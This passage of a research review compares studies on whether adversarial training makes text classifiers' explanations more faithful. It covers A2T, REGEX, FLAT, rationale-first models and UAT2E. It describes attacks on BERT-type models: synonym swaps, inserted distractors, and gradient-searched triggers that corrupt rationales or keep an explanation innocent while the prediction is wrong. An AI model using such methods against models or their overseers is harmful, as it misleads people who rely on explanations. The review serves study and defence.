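In an appendix to the REGEX paper, Li and colleagues report the success rate of one attack, which replaced, shortened or extended names in 400 long film reviews. The attack fooled ordinary BERT on 45 of the 384 reviews it had classified correctly (11.7%) and REGEX on 12 of 372 (3.2%). Here the figures are consistent with one another, and after-attack accuracy was 84.8% for BERT and 90.0% for REGEX.

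This attack was weak, since an ordinary BERT withstood 88% of the attempts. The result therefore doesn't show that REGEX would resist a strong synonym attack such as TextFooler or PWWS. The paper also gives no attack success rates for the versions of REGEX with parts removed, which would best show whether robustness and faithfulness rise together.

### A2T's test of interpretability

Yoo and Qi measured both properties on the same models. They used LIME to rank the words in 1,000 test texts per dataset, then removed the ten most important words one after another. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is

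AOPC = (1 / (K + 1)) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k words) ]

where K is 10, f is the classifier's confidence in the target label and the sum runs over k from 1 to K. They average this over the texts. Like comprehensiveness, the score is high if removing the rationale lowers the classifier's confidence a lot.

| | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T with replacements from a language model | BERT, training on back-translated texts | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, A2T |
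|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 | 6.02 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Short film reviews | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Yelp reviews | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 | 11.10 | −1.09 | −1.01 |

For BERT, the AOPC improved most on the long reviews, where TextFooler's success rate also fell most, from 85% to 66%. On the other two datasets, TextFooler's success rate changed by no more than two percentage points and the AOPC by less than one. These results are consistent with a link between robustness and faithfulness, but three datasets are too few to establish one.

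RoBERTa doesn't fit the pattern. A2T reduced TextFooler's success rate against it on long reviews from 95.2% to 82.4%, but the AOPC rose only from 0.35 to 0.43. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT.

A fault in the measurement seems at least as likely. RoBERTa classified 87.5% of the short reviews correctly, and these average about 20 words. Removing the ten most important words should therefore lower its confidence considerably, yet the AOPC was 0.01. Training BERT on back-translated texts (paraphrases made by translating a text into German and back) lowered its score on the short reviews from 33.43 to 0.39 without hurting its accuracy. A change this large suggests that the ranking or the test failed for that model.

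### A larger test with mixed results

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) questioned A2T's result after testing 32 adversarially trained models, which covered BERT and RoBERTa, four datasets and four attacks. Each training set was half ordinary texts and half adversarial examples from one of the attacks.

Their measure, fidelity, masks words in order of importance according to Integrated Gradients until the label changes. If text k has n words and the label changes after c of them, then

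fidelity = 1 − average of (c / n)

If the label changes after 3 of 12 words, the fidelity is 0.75. The table shows fidelity on unaltered texts as a percentage, before adversarial training and across the four models trained on different attacks.

| | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
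| Tweets about climate change | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity. Fidelity rose for all 16 models trained to detect toxic comments but for only 7 of the other 16, where the changes were small enough that many could be due to chance.

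The large increases for toxic comments are poor evidence of better explanations. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are not toxic, and removing words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it offensive. A good classifier should therefore have low fidelity on this dataset, because its prediction for most comments should stay the same however many words are removed. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same for 86% of the comments, however many words were masked. Fidelity reached 61% after training, so the model's prediction must have changed for many inoffensive comments. If the adversarial examples were mostly disguised toxic comments, the model may have learned to treat damaged text as a sign of abuse.

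A good explanation of a film review can also get a low fidelity score. One classifier labeled "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 99.1%, and Integrated Gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking all three lowered the probability to 71.7%, but masking more words raised it again. The label never changed, so the text received the lowest possible score, even though the ranking put the words that mattered most at the top.

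Crothers and colleagues consider such tests useful for comparing explanations of the same model but advise against using them to compare different models. If they are right, this weakens the results for REGEX and A2T and any negative conclusion from their own 32 models. Random controls like the one for REGEX reduce the problem.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) goes further, citing earlier work to argue that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations in domains other than images. Sun notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model, as they clearly do for Crothers and colleagues.

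### The same answer for the same reasons

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, asked whether a robust model still relies on the same words after a synonym swap. They argue that giving the same answer to both versions of a text isn't enough. In one of their examples, an adversarially trained LSTM labelled both "jacquot's tosca is a treat" and "jacquot's tosca is a cure" as positive. Integrated Gradients ranked "treat" as the most important word in the first and "is" in the second. A model that relies on "is" may well fail on another text with the same replacement.

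They tested four kinds of classifier on four datasets with two attacks, 32 combinations in all. For each combination, they compared the importance rankings of the words in the original and altered texts using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. The table shows the number of combinations by how ordinary adversarial training changed tau.

| | Higher | Unchanged | Lower |
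|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and convolutional networks | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| BERT and DeBERTa | 4 | 3 | 9 |

After-attack accuracy rose in all 32 combinations, so the classifiers became more robust to the attack, but their rankings did not reliably become more consistent. For BERT and DeBERTa, the rankings usually became less consistent. For example, training BERT on TextFooler's examples of news items raised after-attack accuracy from 11.8% to 30.7% but lowered tau from 0.39 to 0.25.

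Chen and Ji's own method, FLAT, trains for consistency directly. It learns an importance score φ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary and multiplies each word's vector by its score. To the usual losses on original and adversarial texts, it adds a penalty for each replaced word:

|φ(original word) − φ(replacement)|

If "marvelous" replaces "fantastic", the two words should have similar importance. FLAT had higher after-attack accuracy and a higher tau than the ordinary model in all 32 combinations. It also had higher after-attack accuracy than ordinary adversarial training every time, although some differences were very small.

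Higher consistency doesn't show that the attributions are faithful. FLAT gives each word the same importance score in every text, which should make the rankings more stable whether or not they describe the classifier's reasoning well.

In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) consider the opposite case, in which the attack changes the prediction. They argue that the explanation should then change too, and propose this as a necessary condition for faithfulness. They applied the test to six attribution methods on three text classification datasets and compared the results with those of tests that remove words.

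Crothers and colleagues found some evidence that attributions respond to successful attacks. Fidelity was 87.9% on film review sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT, compared with 49.1% on unaltered ones. They explain that Integrated Gradients tends to rank the altered words highly, so masking them quickly restores the original label.

### What the experiments varied and measured

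The studies disagree partly because they use "robust" and "better" in different senses. Only the A2T study measures the success rates of several strong attacks and tests faithfulness on the same models.

| Study | Change in training | Measure of robustness | Measure of explanations | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AT-BMC | Altered names and numbers, perturbed word vectors | ASR for three attacks, with inconsistent figures | Token F1 against human marks | More plausible rationales |
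| Li and colleagues, REGEX | Virtual adversarial training, gradient penalty, explanation guidance | ASR for one weak attack | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Usually better scores, partly matched by random words |
| Yoo and Qi, A2T | Synonym swaps | ASR for several attacks | AOPC of LIME rankings | Better for BERT, near zero for RoBERTa |
| Crothers and colleagues | Adversarial examples from four attacks | No ASR for the trained models | Fidelity under masking | No consistent effect |
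| Chen and Ji | Ordinary adversarial training, FLAT | After-attack accuracy for two attacks | Consistency between original and altered texts | Consistent gains only with FLAT |

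## Do models that select a rationale first resist attacks better?

The classifiers in those experiments read the whole text, and their rationales came from an attribution method or a separate tagger. A rationale-first model selects part of the text and predicts from that part alone, so it could resist a distractor sentence by leaving it out. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*

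The tests used only attacks that add text, because a selector can defend only by leaving words out. If an attacker replaces "dull" with "drab", the selector must either pass the altered word to the classifier or leave it out and lose the evidence.

### Selector and predictor

The selector reads a text x and produces z, a string of 1s and 0s that marks which words or sentences to keep. The predictor receives only the kept text, z ⊙ x, and returns a label. Lei and colleagues trained their version of this design without human rationales. Chen and colleagues used one BERT model as the selector and another as the predictor, and compared two ways of selecting.

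VIB (variational information bottleneck) gives each word or sentence a probability of being kept and samples selections from these probabilities during training. It minimizes the average of

−log p(y | z ⊙ x) + β KL( p(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is low when the predictor predicts the correct label y from the selection. The second term pulls the probabilities towards a fixed share of the text, such as 10% of the words. On a new text, VIB keeps the highest-scoring words or sentences up to that share.

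SPECTRA (sparse structured text rationalization) makes no random choices. It looks for the selection that maximizes

score(z) − ½ ‖z‖²

with a cap on how much it may keep. The baseline was a single BERT model that read the full text.

The models selected whole sentences on FEVER (checking claims against a passage), MultiRC and SQuAD, and single words on beer and hotel reviews. The beer reviews were labeled for appearance and the hotel reviews for cleanliness. The share of text the models kept ranged from 10% on the beer reviews to 70% on SQuAD.

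Chen and colleagues inserted a random string of words, a random Wikipedia sentence or a distractor. For the first three datasets, they built the distractor from the claim or question, much as Jia and Liang did. The reviews have no question, so they used a remark about something else, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review.

Besides accuracy, they measured the selections in two ways. Gold rationale F1 is the token F1 from the AT-BMC tests, computed over sentences when the models select sentences. The attack capture rate is the share of the inserted text that the selector keeps, so a selector that keeps none of it has a rate of 0. For LLMs that answer from retrieved documents, *RaCoT* (2025) similarly measures the share of answers that explicitly rely on a distractor, which was as high as 57% for some of the systems tested.

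### Smaller losses, but not always better answers

Random words and Wikipedia sentences lower every model's score by only about one or two points. The table shows the effect of the distractors, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end. SQuAD scores are F1 and the rest are accuracy in percent.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD | Beer | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 | 93.8 → 59.5 | 99.5 → 79.3 |
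| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 94.0 → 59.3 |
| SPECTRA | 84.0 → 76.5 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 95.4 → 89.7 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| Always the most common label | 50.7 | 54.8 | – | 68.9 | 50.0 |

Chen and colleagues compare how many points each model loses under attack. Both rationale-first models, VIB and SPECTRA, lost fewer points than the full-text model on four of the five datasets. On the beer reviews, for example, SPECTRA lost 5.7 points and the full-text model 34.3. On the fifth dataset, the hotel reviews, the full-text model lost 20.2 points, VIB 34.8 and SPECTRA 43.2.

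But the rationale-first models often scored lower before the attack, so their scores had less room to fall. After the attack, VIB was clearly ahead of the full-text model only on FEVER and the beer reviews, and SPECTRA only on the beer reviews. On MultiRC, all three ended within a point of each other. On SQuAD, the full-text model lost the most but still had the highest score.

These distractors are also a weak attack, since nobody searched for the sentence that would do the most damage to each model. The results of Chen and colleagues therefore show only how well the models ignore a ready-made distractor. They expect that strong gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models.

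### Position and wording

On SQuAD, VIB's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the distractor came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Its selector, like the retrained BiDAF, had apparently learned to rely on a sentence's position as well as its content.

The wording of the inserted sentence explains much of the failure on the hotel reviews. When Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB's selector kept the adjective 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", the selector kept it half the time. On the beer reviews, it kept "horrible" or "fabulous" in a remark about tea only 20.5% of the time.

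A selector trained to judge cleanliness can be expected to select "dirty". But if it keeps that word and drops "car", the predictor loses the context showing that the remark isn't about the hotel, which the full-text model still receives. Selecting single words may therefore have made the models easier to fool here.

This problem can occur even when the attack capture rate is low. VIB's rate on the hotel reviews was only 18.4%, but a selector that keeps just one word in five can still keep the one that causes the error, such as "filthy" in "My car is very filthy."

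### Why human rationales didn't help

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of VIB to select the sentences that people had marked (on SQuAD, the sentence containing the answer). Its loss under attack was larger on all three datasets that had such marks, rising from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD.

On MultiRC, human rationales raised gold rationale F1 on the original texts from 15.8 to 36.1, but also raised the attack capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) offers a convincing explanation. People mark the sentences that bear on the question, and the attack adds a sentence that resembles the question. A selector that imitates people by matching topics will choose both. In that paper's experiments, selectors trained only on human rationales kept 60% to 92% of the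 words in the added sentence and 8% to 18% of the other words.

VIB lost more accuracy with human rationales mainly because they had made it more accurate on ordinary texts, and the distractors cancelled that gain. Its scores after the attack were nearly the same with and without human rationales: 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 for both on SQuAD. Human rationales also made the model's selections more plausible.

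### Training the selector to reject inserted text

Chen and colleagues' remedy, augmented rationale training, inserts two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalizes the selector for keeping them. It requires no knowledge of the attack. On FEVER, it cut VIB's drop in accuracy under attack from 5.2 points to 0.6, and accuracy on the original texts stayed almost the same, at 87.6%. (One table in the paper gives the earlier drop as 4.2, but the accuracies beside it differ by 5.2.) For the version trained on human rationales, the drop shrank from 8.8 points to 3.9.

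The next table shows what the selectors kept on FEVER when the distractor came first.

| | VIB | VIB, retrained | VIB with human rationales | VIB with human rationales, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 31.8% | 65.4% | 11.3% | 63.5% |
| Evidence and distractor | 34.3% | 6.0% | 76.7% | 25.4% |
| Distractor only | 22.0% | 3.2% | 11.5% | 4.2% |
| Neither | 12.0% | 25.4% | 0.4% | 6.8% |

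Before this training, VIB was set to keep only about 40% of the sentences but kept the distractor in 56% of cases, more often than an average sentence. After the training, it kept the distractor in 9% of cases.

Before the training, VIB was 91.1% accurate when it kept only the evidence and 73.6% when it kept only the distractor. Some of that gap may arise because obvious evidence makes a passage easier both to select from and to classify. The training also doubled the share of cases in which VIB kept neither. VIB had been right in 77.7% of such cases before the training, so it could often predict the label without the sentence people had marked.

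Surprisingly, a selector trained with unrelated Wikipedia sentences learns to reject distractors tailored to the question. It may have learned to detect when a sentence doesn't fit the surrounding passage, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained selectors on the distractors, with a label for every inserted word. BERT's accuracy on attacked FEVER passages was 78.9% with ordinary training, 84.8% with adversarial training and 87.7% with a selector trained this way. The selector let through 0.2% of the inserted words. It let through 28% on SQuAD distractors that people had rewritten, which weren't in its training data, but the model's F1 was still higher (83.1) than with adversarial training (80.4).

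However, this selector also kept 97% of the original words on FEVER and nearly 100% on SQuAD, so it works as a filter and its "rationale" explains almost nothing. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues combined distractors with human rationales in training, the selector kept only 24% of the original FEVER words, and accuracy under attack was 87.5%. On that dataset, then, using a short rationale reduced robustness very little. On MultiRC, the combination helped BERT but hurt RoBERTa. The researchers tested only this kind of distractor and say that the method still needs to be checked against unknown attacks.

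### What the predictor can't see and the selector can

The usual argument that rationale-first models are faithful is that the predictor sees only the rationale, so the selected words must have been responsible for the prediction (*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, 2025). AT-BMC's structure does not guarantee this.

The guarantee holds even when the model is wrong, so a fragile model can still give an informative rationale. If VIB selects "filthy" from the remark about a car and classifies a clean hotel as dirty, the rationale correctly identifies the word that caused the error.

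But the selector reads the whole text, and nothing in the rationale reveals why it chose those words. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how much this can conceal:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole review and decides on a label.
2. The selector keeps the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
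3. The predictor learns that one word means positive and two mean negative.

This model can be as accurate as the ordinary classifier, and its predictor uses only the rationale. But the rationale doesn't show why the model chose the label. A subtler selector could choose the label first, then keep the three most positive or most negative words to match, and its rationales would look sensible.

Chen and colleagues suggest that robustness tests measure how crucial a rationale is to a model's decision more accurately than overlap with human marks does. Zheng and colleagues' example limits that claim. If the classifier hidden in the selector also ignored distractors, the whole model would resist the attack even though the selector made the decision.

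Zheng and colleagues also changed single words in film review sentences without trying to fool the model, for example replacing "piece" with "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. For the first model, over 70% of the changes in selection were at words other than the edited one. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and edited sentences, and got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would by guessing.

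### Rationales made of punctuation

A selector can learn to send such signals without being designed to. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the entire rationale for a positive beer review is a full stop. Full stops are equally common in good and bad reviews, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from good ones, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which encourages the selector to keep picking them from good reviews.

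Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review to show how easily it learns such signals. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training texts. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had learned accidental patterns.

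Their remedy uses an attacker that selects words from the review itself. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker picks full stops from negative reviews. Training then pushes the predictor to rate such selections as equally likely to be positive or negative. On the beer reviews labelled for appearance, this raised the rationales' F1 against human annotations from 48.8 to 57.8 when the selector kept about 10% of the words.

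Liu and colleagues also report an attack success rate, but theirs measures how often the attacker's selection receives the wrong label. The rate was very high without the remedy and about 50% with it. The aim is 50%, because with two labels a predictor that treats the selection as uninformative can only guess. For the usual attack success rate, 50% would be a poor result.

### Attacks on the rationale itself

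An attacker may want to make a model look untrustworthy without changing its answers. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, developed such an attack, UAT2E. It inserts the same meaningless words into every text and searches for the words a that maximize the average of

D(rationale after, rationale before) − β × D(prediction after, prediction before)

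where D measures the difference and β sets the penalty for changing the prediction. The attack has full access to the model, follows the gradient to find candidate words, and places five words at each of five positions. One version tries to make the selector drop its original choices, and another tries to make it select only the inserted words.

UAT2E barely changed SPECTRA's accuracy on beer reviews, which fell from 91.7% to 91.1%, so an ordinary attack success rate would count nearly every attack as a failure. But gold rationale F1 fell from 38.6 to 26.9, and the selector kept 51% of the inserted words. Distractors like those of Chen and colleagues lowered the same type of model's accuracy much more, from 91.1% to 76.9%, but F1 fell by only about a point and the capture rate was 15%.

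The rationales selected after the attack may still be faithful, because the predictor reached its answer from those words. Many of them consisted largely of punctuation or other meaningless words, which suggests that the predictor had learned signals like the full stop. UAT2E thus makes the rationales much less plausible and exposes a weakness that the original rationales did not show.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues also tested whether making a model's predictions robust protects its rationales. They trained rationale-first models on the altered copies that Li and colleagues had made for AT-BMC, then attacked the rationales. The training didn't significantly protect the rationales, and the attacks damaged one model's rationales more than before. Training the models on human rationales didn't help either.

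*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates the reverse attack on time series data. The attack forces a wrong prediction while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class, so a person who checks only the explanation would not notice. A rationale-first text model has some protection against this, since a predictor that receives the same words in the same positions must return the same label. The attacker would have to change a word inside the rationale or get the selector to add one, though a single word such as "filthy" may be enough to change the label.
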